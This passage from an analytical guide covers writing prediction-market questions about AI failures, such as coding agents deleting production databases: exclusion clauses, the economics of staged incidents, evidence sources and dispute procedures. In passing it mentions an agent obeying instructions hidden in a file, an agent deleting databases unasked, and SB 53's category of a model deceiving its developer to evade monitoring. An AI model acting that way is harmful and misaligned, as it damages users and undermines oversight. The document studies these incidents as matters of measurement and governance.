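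Even an error of that size matters for a yes/no question. Suppose the operator expects 20 incidents and sets the threshold at 30. The chance of reaching it is 96% if the true average is 40, and practically zero if the true average is 10. It is therefore safer to collect counts from the chosen source for a few quarters before setting a threshold. An operator who can't wait should prefer a payoff that rises steadily with the count, because traders can then correct a poor estimate through the price.

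## Writing organic-only criteria and exclusions for elicited outputs

With a high threshold, provoked incidents still count, so the threshold works only if one participant can't produce enough of them to affect the resolution. The operator can also refuse to count them by adding an *exclusion clause*, a term saying that incidents of a stated origin do not count towards resolution. Polymarket's Moltbook question had an exclusion clause for humans posing as agents, but the terms on Struct contain no such clause for people who had bet on the outcome.

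A clause excluding every elicited output would be too broad, since many of them are organic. The operator first has to decide which origins to count.

### Five ways a failure can start

The table applies a scale of origins to the coding-agent question.

| Origin | Example | Count it? | What excluding it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | An agent deletes a live database while fixing a bug | Yes | The main thing the question is meant to forecast |
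| Careless use | A developer gives an agent administrator rights and keeps no backups | Yes | Probably a large share of real losses |
| Deliberate elicitation by an outsider | A thief hides instructions in a file, and a company's agent obeys them | Yes, if the victim didn't agree to the risk | How well the product resists attack |
| Official testing | The developer's testers try to make the agent delete a practice database | No, unless the harm spreads beyond the test | Early evidence of faults |
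| Elicitation by a participant or their associate | A holder of Yes contracts has an agent wipe a shell company's database | No | Any genuine fault that the cheat found |

Careless use is the easiest origin to fake, because an honest founder in a hurry might set up an agent exactly as the owner of the shell company did. A clause against carelessness would exclude the staged incident, but also many of the accidents that an insurer has to pay for.

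Whether an incident caused by an outsider should count depends on who is harmed. If an agent follows a thief's hidden instructions and deletes a company's data, the company has suffered a loss, and its insurer will want to know how often that happens. Nobody is harmed when a reporter gets an agent to delete the reporter's own test database. A clause that mentions only deliberate elicitation can't separate these cases, because the thief and the reporter both intended to cause a deletion.

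Questions about what a chatbot will say need a different rule, because a persistent user can often get a forbidden answer and may be the only person who reads it. The operator could count only forbidden answers given to users who hadn't asked for forbidden content. The forecast would then no longer estimate how easily people can defeat the chatbot's safeguards, but a test with a fixed number of attempts would measure that better than a bet.

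Official testing produces many failures, so a question that counted them would mostly be about how much testing developers do and how much of it they publish. Questions should exclude these failures only when they stay within the test, so that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in still count.

### Intent, stake and setting

An operator can decide whether an incident was organic by looking at what the person who caused it wanted, whether that person had bet money on the question, or where the failure happened.

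US liability policies commonly exclude damage that the policyholder expected or intended, but cover damage from carelessness. This works tolerably well because the insurer knows who the policyholder is, can demand documents before paying, and can refuse one dishonest claim without affecting anyone else's policy. The operator of an open question may not know any of the people involved, and an exclusion affects everyone who holds Yes, including those who had nothing to do with the cheating.

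A test of intent also has to specify which intent counts. If the clause excludes any deletion that somebody wanted, it excludes sabotage by criminals and angry employees. If it excludes only deletions that somebody caused in order to profit from the question, it exactly matches the definition of provoking, but the operator then has to prove what a stranger was thinking. Macey and Enriques prefer refusing to list such contracts, partly to avoid having to "reconstruct subjective motivation after the event".

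A stake test excludes an incident if anyone who caused it stood to gain from a Yes resolution, so the resolver doesn't have to judge motive. An operator that knows who its customers are can check its own accounts, but it will miss bets on other platforms and bets by friends. The test will also exclude some genuine accidents. This error is small for a question about a popular product. If one user in 1,000 holds Yes contracts, and these users have as many accidents as everyone else, the test wrongly excludes about one organic incident in 1,000. The error is a bigger problem when the question names one company and half its engineers have bet on Yes.

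A test of setting distinguishes failures in real use from failures in a trial. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, includes such a test. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. One of the four kinds of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

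The other three kinds do not have this exclusion. Each requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and that harm matters wherever it started. An operator can do the same by ignoring test results that hurt nobody and counting real damage in any setting.

SB 53's wording is also narrower than a general exclusion for testing. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its programming skills, the incident can still count, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. The difficult cases depend on what "this behavior" means. Testers who ask a model to break into a practice network don't want it to break into a real company, but a lawyer could argue that the clause covers both. The law's definitions don't include "evaluation".

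None of this would stop a bettor from causing the incident. The owner of the shell company isn't running an evaluation, so the deletion would count under a clause copied from SB 53. California wrote its exclusion to keep test results out of a reporting system, so an operator also needs a clause covering incidents caused by people with a stake in the outcome.

### A default that hurt nobody

Credit markets have dealt with a similar trick. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company fails to pay what it owes. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) describes a refinancing that the US real estate company Hovnanian negotiated at the end of 2017. The deal required one of its subsidiaries to buy some of its bonds, and Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment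 on those bonds while paying all its other bondholders. The missed payment would cost the company almost nothing, but people expected it to trigger the swaps.

Agreeing not to pay the subsidiary was the corporate equivalent of wiping an empty database. Sellers of the swaps sued, alleging market manipulation among other things. Under the settlement, the agreement was waived, so there was no default to rule on.

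The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard terms for these contracts, then changed those terms. Under ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the company. The change took effect in January 2020, and by then more than 1,300 firms had signed up to apply it to their existing contracts.

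The test is clever because it doesn't start with anyone's motive. It asks whether the missed payment has anything to do with the company's financial health, which is what a swap is meant to track. The guidance that comes with it lists signs of an arranged default, and several of them carry over to a deleted database:

| Sign of an arranged default | Equivalent for a deleted database |
|---|---|
| Only the company's affiliates held the unpaid debt | Only the owner lost anything |
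| The company had enough cash, and no technical fault stopped the payment | The agent did what its owner told it to do |
| The company paid up soon after the grace period ended | The owner restored everything the next day |
| An agreement existed whose essential purpose was to trigger the swaps | Somebody arranged the deletion to win the bet |

The guidance sensibly covers agreements "whether or not evidenced in writing", since people who collude rarely sign contracts. It also allows for mixed motives. Lenders who hold swaps may refuse to help rescue a failing company unless the swaps pay out. If the company misses a payment to get their help, and would otherwise probably go bankrupt, the guidance generally treats the rescue as the essential purpose of the missed payment. An operator could apply the same reasoning to a tester who happens to hold a few Yes contracts.

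ISDA acknowledges in its guidance that its test may also exclude missed payments that nobody arranged for the sake of a swap, if they had some cause other than financial weakness. Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) pointed out that the change requires a subjective judgement. In its proposal, ISDA (2019) accepted this but argued that the uncertainty is partly useful, because people have less reason to arrange a default when they can't be sure it will pay.

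That argument is weaker for AI incidents. Arranging a corporate default takes lawyers, lenders and a willing company, so serious doubt about the payout may be enough to deter people. Someone who can get a forbidden answer from a chatbot for $30 will accept a lot of doubt about the payout.

For the coding-agent question, a similar test would require that the owner did not want the deletion and that it caused a real loss. This excludes the empty database without anyone having to establish who bet. ISDA accepts either a financial cause or a financial effect, but an operator should require both an unwanted deletion and a real loss, because a cheat can easily pretend not to have wanted the deletion.

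### An exclusion that surprised the traders

Even a well-motivated exclusion can fail if participants don't notice it. Kalshi's market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader attracted more than $50 million in trading, according to Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*. A military strike killed him on 28 February 2026, and many holders of Yes expected $1 per contract. Kalshi halted the market and invoked a "death carve-out", which prevents the market from resolving Yes when the outcome involves a person's death. It paid each contract at the last traded price before the death.

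The clause serves a similar purpose to an exclusion for provoked incidents, because it keeps anyone from profiting from a killing. Traders soon sued. *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with ‘Death Carveout’* reports their argument that, under the rules on Kalshi's website, the market would resolve to Yes simply "if Ali Khamenei leaves office before March 1, 2026", and that people naturally took this to include dying. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the exclusion had always been in the market's rules. He also apologised to users and, DL News reports, acknowledged that some of them would prefer markets without the exclusion because the rules would be simpler.

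Both sides could be right about the text. The headline was about whether Khamenei would be out, but the rules excluded one of the most likely ways for an 86-year-old to leave a job he had held for decades. Traders who read the full rules and traders who read only the headline were betting on different events at the same price. A question about coding agents would have the same fault if its title were about whether an agent will "delete a company's production database" and a later clause excluded any deletion that somebody requested. The title should include "without anyone asking it to".

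DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi reimbursed all fees and net losses after the confusion. Kalshi later filed an amendment with the CFTC that it described as clarifying existing practice. It can now halt trading when it has good reason to think that the person has died, will die soon or is involved in events that could be fatal, and a review committee can set a fair value for the contracts. Halting trading reduces the risk of people trading on the news while Kalshi decides what to do. The rule also gives Kalshi a lot of discretion, and traders who lose money may resent that as much as a hidden clause.

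### Did The New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

People can agree on what an AI system produced and still disagree for years about what made it do so. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products and that "[n]ormal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). According to OpenAI, getting the results took tens of thousands of attempts, a bug, and deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and the prompts still had to include parts of the articles.

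IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had only typed in the first few words or sentences of its articles. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

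Both sides say that the prompts contained text from the articles, but they disagree about how many attempts it took to get the outputs and whether an ordinary user would prompt the same way. The printed outputs don't resolve either point, so an operator who sees only a screenshot can't settle them. A clause against "adversarial" prompting would not have resolved the dispute, because each side would have applied the word differently.

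In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the publishers proceed with their claims that OpenAI contributed to users' infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied on the examples and on allegations of widely publicised infringement by users. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are sufficient for the claims to proceed, so the ruling doesn't establish how the Times obtained its outputs.

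OpenAI holds the best evidence about normal use, which is its record of what normal users do. The publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the hacking claim. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that might. Stein upheld the order to hand them over. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, two years after the original accusation, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI had a filter to block the reproduction of protected text.

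An operator can't order a developer to do this, and participants won't wait two years for their money. The Times also had a large financial interest in the outputs, though it held no bet. Its examples were both elicited and organic by the definitions used here, so anyone writing a question on whether ChatGPT will reproduce a news article has to state whether outputs like these count.

### What a 60% chance of getting caught is worth

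No operator will catch every provoked incident. We can calculate the effect of catching some of them using the earlier market maker example, with *b* at $1,000, Yes at 5 cents and an attempt that succeeds 90% of the time. Assuming no organic incidents, a participant facing no exclusion buys until the price reaches 90 cents and expects to gain about $2,376.

Now suppose that the operator catches 60% of provoked incidents and that the question then resolves No. The chance of a Yes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A participant who ignored this and bought the same 5,142 contracts would lose about $400 on average. But a sensible one stops buying at 36 cents. That takes 2,369 contracts at a cost of $395, and the profit if the question resolves Yes is $1,974. The expected gain is

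0.36 × $1,974 − 0.64 × $395 = about $458.

Cheating has become much less profitable, but it's still worth doing if it costs $30. The cheat has simply placed a smaller bet.

If the operator refunds everybody when it catches a provoked incident, there are three possible results. The question resolves Yes 36% of the time, it resolves No 10% of the time because the attempt fails, and the participant gets the money back in the other 54%. Since a refund costs nothing, the participant cares only about the first two results, and among those the chance of a Yes is 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%. The participant therefore buys up to 78 cents, spending $1,475 for a possible profit of $2,751, and expects to gain

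0.36 × $2,751 − 0.10 × $1,475 = about $843.

The result of Kalshi's method, paying at the last price, depends heavily on which price the operator uses. A participant who buys Yes contracts until the price rises from 5 to 90 cents pays 44 cents per contract on average. If the operator detects the cheating and pays everyone the last price before the incident, the participant receives 90 cents per contract and still makes $2,376. Paying the 5-cent price from before the purchases avoids this, but the operator has to know when the buying began, which is difficult to tell if the participant spreads the purchases over weeks.

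| What the operator does with a provoked incident it catches | Expected gain if it catches 60% | Share it must catch to cut the gain to $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves No | $458 | 88% |
| Pays the 5-cent price from before the purchases | $523 | 92% |
| Refunds everyone | $843 | 96% |
| Pays the last price before the incident | about $2,220 | No share is enough |

A participant has more to gain by making the attempt in private and betting only after it has worked. With a No rule, the expected gain at 60% detection rises to about $556. With refunds, the participant can't lose money and expects to gain close to $1,200 at the same detection rate, or 40% of the $2,996 ceiling. The operator would have to catch 99% of such cases to bring that gain down to about $30.

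The shell company owner's deletion is also practically certain to work, but staging it costs $600. At 60% detection, the scheme loses about $44 on average under a No rule, even without any penalty, but makes nearly $600 under a refund rule. With a No rule, a moderately good investigator can therefore protect a question whose incidents are fairly expensive to provoke, but would have to be almost perfect to protect one that a $30 chatbot answer could settle.

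Catching 88% by looking at trades alone is unrealistic. Macey and Enriques describe how Mitts and Ofir screened two years of Polymarket trades for suspicious positions. The 197,705 flagged positions that had settled won 75.03% of the time, only slightly more than the 74.35% their prices implied. The screen was deliberately broad, and the highest-scoring positions won much more often than their prices implied. But a well-timed purchase could come from a cheat, an employee who had heard about the deletion, or a lucky guesser, and the trading record looks the same for all three.

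### Hired helpers, hidden prompts and false accusations

Participants will also adapt to the wording. If the clause excludes only incidents caused by "a participant", a participant can pay someone without an account to cause one. The clause therefore has to cover anyone a participant asked, paid or encouraged, even someone who doesn't know about the bet. For example, a participant could advertise a $200 prize for the first person to film a coding agent deleting a live database, and the winner could truthfully deny any connection with a prediction market.

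Hiding the prompt is even easier. A participant can publish the agent's last message and leave out the 40 instructions that led to it. They can also put the decisive instruction in a file the agent reads during the task, so the conversation looks innocent. Requiring the full record helps, but a participant who controls the computer can edit it. A clause can make unexplained gaps count against an incident qualifying, but it would also exclude incidents at honest companies where the agent deleted the records along with everything else.

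An exclusion clause also gives holders of No a reason to make false accusations. Suppose a real company has a real accident and Yes jumps to 95 cents. Someone who buys No at 5 cents and persuades the operator that the deletion was staged can make up to $2,996, the same as someone who provokes an incident when Yes is at 5 cents. The accuser needs only a convincing fake message in which the company's founder mentions a bet, and doesn't need an AI agent.

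Refunds weaken this temptation for late buyers, who would only get their 5 cents back. They don't remove it for people who paid 95 cents for No before the accident and would otherwise lose everything. Paying at the price from before the incident is dangerous because someone who bought No for 5 cents after the news would receive 95 cents. An operator who uses that method must cancel every trade made after the incident, which requires knowing when it happened.

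A more elaborate trick is to make a real incident look staged. A holder of No might buy Yes contracts in the name of an engineer at the affected company, or announce a reward for deletions a day after hearing about one and backdate the post. If the clause excludes any incident in which somebody connected with the company held Yes, a few dollars of planted contracts could exclude a genuine accident. The clause should exclude an incident only if a participant's act caused it, so that contracts in an engineer's account are not enough on their own.

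### Who has to prove what

Under ISDA's guidance, the committee that rules on defaults has no duty to investigate and may presume that a missed payment is genuine unless it has information suggesting otherwise. This keeps rulings quick, and it works because arranged defaults are rare and usually leave public documents.

The same presumption could be badly wrong for an AI incident. In the earlier example of a product with a 5% organic probability and a price of 30 cents, about 25 of every 30 incidents would be provoked, so an operator who presumed every incident genuine would be wrong about five times out of six. If the chance of provocation were only 1%, about one incident in six would be provoked, and the presumption would be reasonable. The burden of proof should therefore depend on how easily people can cause the incident.

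Putting the whole burden of proof on those who want a Yes can instead exclude genuine incidents. They would have to prove that nobody had arranged the deletion, which is impossible, and the affected company may not care about the forecasting question. If the company refuses to answer inquiries, a genuine incident won't count. If this happens to 30% of organic incidents, an organic probability of 5% would produce a price of 3.5 cents, and an insurer would underestimate the danger unless it knew how many incidents the operator had rejected.

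Under US insurance law, the policyholder generally has to prove that the loss falls within the policy, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion has to prove that it applies. Operators can divide the burden of proof in a similar way. Someone who claims a Yes should have to establish facts that a real victim could easily document, such as having customers who were paying before the question opened. If anyone alleges provocation, they should have to connect the incident to a person with a stake in the outcome. A shell company usually can't establish the facts needed for a Yes, so the operator rarely has to investigate its owner's bets.

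The standard of proof also matters. Requiring near certainty would let most cheats through, since few will confess. A "more likely than not" standard would catch more of them but also wrongly exclude more accidents. If an incident costs little to cause and the operator would need near certainty before excluding anything, the operator should change the threshold or drop the question, because the arithmetic above shows that a weak exclusion clause is not enough.

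If the operator finds that an incident was provoked, it is normally best to ignore the incident and leave the question open, so that it resolves No unless an organic incident occurs before the deadline. This deters cheating more than a refund does and keeps the price based on the probability of an organic incident. A refund is more suitable when the operator can't tell what happened, because it doesn't require a finding either way, but participants on both sides can profit by creating that doubt. Paying at an earlier price is useful mainly when an excluded event makes the original question meaningless, as Khamenei's death did. A provoked database deletion at one company doesn't make the question meaningless, because another company could still lose a database.

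### Three clauses

An operator could put the following condition on the incident itself:

> A deletion counts only if the company had paying customers before this question opened, nobody with authority over the database asked the agent to delete it, and the company or its customers suffered a real loss as a result.

This excludes the shell company without requiring any evidence about bets. But an owner can conceal the request, or phrase it as a harmless tidy-up and claim not to have wanted the result. The deletion would also count if a cheat bought a failing business that still had a few customers, or attacked a stranger's company.

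A second clause deals with people who have a stake:

> A deletion does not count if it would not have happened without an act by someone who stood to gain from a Yes on this or any other platform, or by anyone that person asked, paid or encouraged. It still counts if that person held contracts but did nothing to cause it.

The clause covers hired helpers and resists planted contracts. But the operator can't see accounts on other platforms and may never learn who paid whom. The clause also excludes an accident caused by an honest engineer who had bought Yes, and colleagues who knew about the bet could easily get a genuine incident thrown out.

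The last clause sets the burden of proof and the payment:

> The operator will count a deletion that meets the other terms unless, on the evidence, the stake clause more likely than not excludes it. The operator will ignore an excluded deletion and leave the question open. If the operator cannot decide within 60 days of the deadline, it will return every participant's stake.

Participants know in advance what happens in each case, which Kalshi's traders apparently did not. The refund is the weak point, because a holder of No who faces a total loss can get a refund by keeping the argument going for 60 days, and a cheat who hides the evidence well enough to cause doubt risks nothing. Removing the refund would force the operator to rule on cases it doesn't understand, so how well the clause works depends on the evidence the operator can get.

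## Choosing evidence that a participant cannot supply

The owner of the shell company produces most of the evidence about the deletion: the screenshots, the agent's last message and the angry post that a reporter then quotes. If the resolution source accepts that evidence, careful criteria do little to prevent manipulation. Participants who bet on No could instead hide evidence if they work somewhere that can keep an incident out of the record.

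### What the existing records accept

The table compares the sources that an operator is most likely to consider.

| Source | Who can add to it | Checks | Delay | What it misses | Who can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit, and editors decide | At least one source must support the claim | Days to years | Incidents that nobody wrote about | Holders of Yes, by publishing an account and submitting it |
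| OECD's monitor | Nobody directly, since it collects news | Language models sort the articles | Depends on the press | Incidents that the press ignored | Holders of Yes, by getting press coverage |
| Reports to regulators | Mainly developers | The regulator may investigate | 15 days under SB 53, but the public may never see the report | Smaller harms, including most deleted databases | Holders of No at the developer |
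| Developers' disclosures | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer chooses | Embarrassing failures, and those on customers' servers | Holders of No at the developer |
| Independent investigations | The investigator | Logs and interviews, where people cooperate | Often months | Nearly all incidents | Whoever controls the logs |

The AI Incident Database is public and numbers its entries, but Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records publicly documented allegations and does not independently rule on every factual claim. One source is enough if it clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm. The editors include harm whether it was accidental, negligent or malicious, so a staged deletion could qualify as easily as a real one. They also include near misses, so an entry doesn't establish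 that anyone lost data.

The AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) reproduces a Substack post titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS". The editors attached it to an incident in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and snapshots. Nothing suggests that anyone staged this deletion, but the shell company's owner could write a similar post and submit the link the same day.

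Editors attach later articles about an event to its existing entry, so a participant can't inflate a count by getting five outlets to cover one deletion. Separate deletions by the same agent with similar causes are called "variants" and count as distinct incidents. A campaign can also have one entry for the whole and others for its parts, so an operator who adds up entries may count the same harm twice.

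The count also depends on what the editors choose to research. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because reports about its election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, almost five years earlier. If a question counted new entries, a participant could try to create a cluster by submitting a batch of old, well-documented deletions, without causing any new ones.

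Reports to regulators are harder to fake, but participants can't see them. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from California's public-records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will combine and anonymise them. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the state doesn't have to review those reports. The EU's AI Act likewise has developers report to regulators rather than the public. An operator can accept a regulator's published finding as evidence but shouldn't rely on getting one.

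A developer often has the best record of what an agent received and did, and can withhold it. If the developer admits that its agent deleted a customer's database without being asked, that is strong evidence for Yes, because the admission may reduce its sales. Silence is only weak evidence for No, because the developer may not know about the deletion or may prefer not to announce it, and an employee who has bet on No can profit by leaving a customer's complaint unanswered.

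An outside investigator with access to the logs can try to find out who asked for the deletion, which a database editor doesn't attempt. But few incidents are investigated this way, and the investigations are slow. The French inquiry into the Paris temperature readings was still open three months after the spikes.

The databases are therefore more useful for finding incidents than for settling a question. An operator can search them for possible cases and then apply the question's criteria to the evidence behind each entry. A listing should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a Yes.

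### Evidence from people with nothing to gain

Requiring two sources helps only if they learned of the incident separately. Suppose a fabricated deletion has a 30% chance of fooling any one source. If two sources check it independently, the chance of fooling both is 9%. If both repeat the founder's post, the chance is still 30%. Ten press articles that rely on the affected user amount to one source. A second database cannot always confirm the first, because it may reuse the first one's reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

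For a deleted database, the cloud provider is a good second source because its logs can show which account sent the command and when. The database's owner can't easily edit those logs or the developer's record of the agent's instructions. The operator should ask for both as soon as someone reports an incident, since companies eventually delete their logs.

The owner of the shell company could cause a real deletion there, and genuine logs would show it. The criteria should therefore also require a statement from someone who lost something and has no stake in the question, such as a customer whose bookings vanished. The customer would declare in writing that they hold no contracts, and show proof of a payment made before the question opened. A friend of the owner could lie, but the owner would need that friend as an accomplice, and both would take a greater legal risk. If the false statement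 left the owner with a 10% chance of losing $20,000, the provocation cost in the earlier example would rise from $850 to $2,600. With Yes at 5 cents, the operator could then raise *b* from $284 to about $870 without making cheating profitable.

To avoid excluding too many real victims, the operator can accept either the provider's log or the developer's, along with the customer's statement.

### Separate deadlines for the event and its confirmation

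A deletion on 30 March 2027 might not become public until April. If the coding-agent question doesn't say whether such a deletion counts, participants will argue about it, as traders did over Polymarket's market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. That day, Polymarket added a note to the market saying that confirmation outside the market's time frame did not qualify. Traders challenged two No rulings, and in the final vote 98.6% of the voting power supported No.

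That majority is weak evidence of what the original rule meant because, as one trader pointed out, the voters had to follow Polymarket's rules, which by then included the note. The filing is good evidence that the sale happened in time. If the rules had required a sale by 31 May and confirmation by, say, 30 June, there would have been little to dispute.

The two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on 3 July over the ruling. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that they allege breach of contract, unjust enrichment and deceptive practices, among other things. They say the filing was the market's designated resolution source, and they want the $1 per share they believe Polymarket owes them, plus other damages and an injunction. The suit appears to be pending.

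*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,549 clarifications that Polymarket added to its rules, in records covering 185,550 questions. Of the clarifications that Nechepurenko matched to a formal request for a ruling, 83% came after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. The system can create a request long before anyone could know the outcome, so many of these notes may have been harmless repairs. A note added after the event is much more suspect, because both the operator and the traders can then see who benefits from it. Commenting on the Strategy dispute, Galaxy Research recommended making the criteria final when a market opens.

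Even when a question's rules are clear, the incident, the first report that meets those rules and the ruling may fall on three different dates. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule, because the ruling comes later and its timing depends on the dispute process. For the coding-agent question, the operator could require the deletion to happen by the end of 31 March 2027, Coordinated Universal Time, and the evidence to arrive by 30 April.

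Without the extra month, a question that ran for 120 days would miss about a sixth of incidents if reports took 20 days to appear. The extra month also makes suppression harder, because anyone at the affected company who has bet on No must keep the incident quiet for longer.

Accepting evidence after the event deadline makes backdating possible. A participant whose agent refused to delete anything in March could get it to do so on 5 April and claim that the deletion happened a week earlier. The date should come from a log that the participant doesn't control. Trading should also stop at the event deadline. One trader in Polymarket's market on Strategy claimed to have lost $500,000 by betting on Yes after Polymarket allegedly left the market open on 1 June. By then Strategy's sale was public, and people were betting on how Polymarket's rules would apply to it.

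### When the record changes

Editors of the AI Incident Database revise titles, merge records and change tags, so an entry may change after the deadline. An operator who uses the database should save a copy of the relevant entries on 30 April and resolve the question from that copy. The database's exports can lag behind the live site, as Atherton and McGregor note, so the operator should save the live pages too.

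A fixed date also gives participants a deadline to aim for. According to one version of the AI Incident Database front page, editors process fully detailed submissions before bare links, so a cheating participant could get a well-prepared submission processed before a volunteer's hurried one. Until the operator rules, it should still consider later evidence that a saved entry is false.

The publisher may also change its method while the question is open. The second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026, expanded the standard tags for AI agents and AI coding assistants. Editors can add these to old records but don't have to. If a question opened in September and counted tagged entries, its count could therefore have risen without any new failures. The simplest rule is to apply the definitions from the day the question opened. If that becomes impossible, the operator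 should switch to a backup source named in the original terms, or refund everyone if there isn't one.

### Who should make the ruling

On Polymarket's international platform, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA make the final decision on disputed markets, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes a Barron's analysis of 50 randomly chosen votes. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

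The Wall Street Journal investigated the same system in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). The newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that roughly one dispute in five had a voter with a direct stake, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Barron's figure is equivalent to 72%. The difference is too large for the small sample to explain, so the two analyses probably covered different periods or identified stakes differently.

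Neither finding proves that bets changed votes, since someone who thinks the answer is Yes has reason both to buy Yes and to vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not affected any outcome. Polymarket replied that penalties discourage incorrect votes and that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year. The 0.21% figure is little reassurance for incident questions, because a dispute over who caused a deletion is the kind that ends in a vote.

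Voters may also be able to profit without changing the result. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. The price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced support for it on Discord. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No. Anyone who knew of either announcement beforehand could have traded on it.

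A token vote is particularly unsuited to disputes about an incident's origin. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some outcomes take much more effort to check than others, and that UMA's incentives may be too weak to justify the work of checking a difficult one. Reading server logs could take a voter hours, while copying the expected majority takes a minute. Several people told DL News that voters copy the expected majority to avoid penalties, and in 26 of 30 disputed markets the winning side had at least 95% of the vote. A related objection on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) is that these systems depend on honest voters converging on an obvious answer, which many disputes don't have.

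UMA votes are also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that 13 wallets held more than 65% of them, enough to pass a resolution. Liu and colleagues describe a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. It resolved Yes although no qualifying agreement existed, and the system had no independent check on the vote. They propose that anyone who posts a deposit should be able to appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of people who voted wrongly. That would deter obviously false votes, but the reviewer would still have to work out who caused the incident.

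An operator can instead make the ruling itself, as Kalshi does. It can inspect its own trading records, keep a victim's logs confidential and answer for its mistakes. But it may have money at stake in the ruling. Suppose the operator funds the market maker from the earlier example, with *b* at $1,000 and Yes starting at 5 cents, and participants push the price to 90 cents. A Yes ruling then costs the operator $2,890 and a No ruling earns it $2,251, so it is more than $5,000 better off if it rules No.

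A named panel of three people avoids this conflict if they hold no contracts and receive the same fee whatever they decide. Panelists can read confidential logs and have reputations to protect. However, participants know whom to bribe or harass, and at $500 each the panel would cost $1,500, about half the maximum winnings from one uninterrupted purchase in that market. As a practical compromise, the operator can make routine rulings, while a standing panel serves many questions and hears only appeals and disputes about origin. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early, and those don't need a panel.

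### A procedure for disputes about origin

The draft clauses for the coding-agent question give the operator 60 days from the deadline, which ends on 30 May 2027. A dispute about origin could run as follows:

1. Anyone who claims a Yes sends in the evidence by 30 April. The operator publishes a summary within two days and asks the company, its cloud provider and the agent's developer to preserve their logs.
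2. Anyone who believes that a participant provoked the deletion objects by 7 May. The objection has to describe the act and connect it to someone with a stake. The objector discloses their own contracts and pays a $100 deposit, which they lose only if the panel finds that they knew the accusation was false.
3. The operator sends the objection to the company and to the person it accuses, who have until 17 May to answer. The panel reads the logs in confidence, and both sides receive a summary.
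4. By 30 May, the panel decides by majority whether the stake clause more likely than not excludes the deletion. The operator publishes the reasons with the ruling and pays nobody before then.

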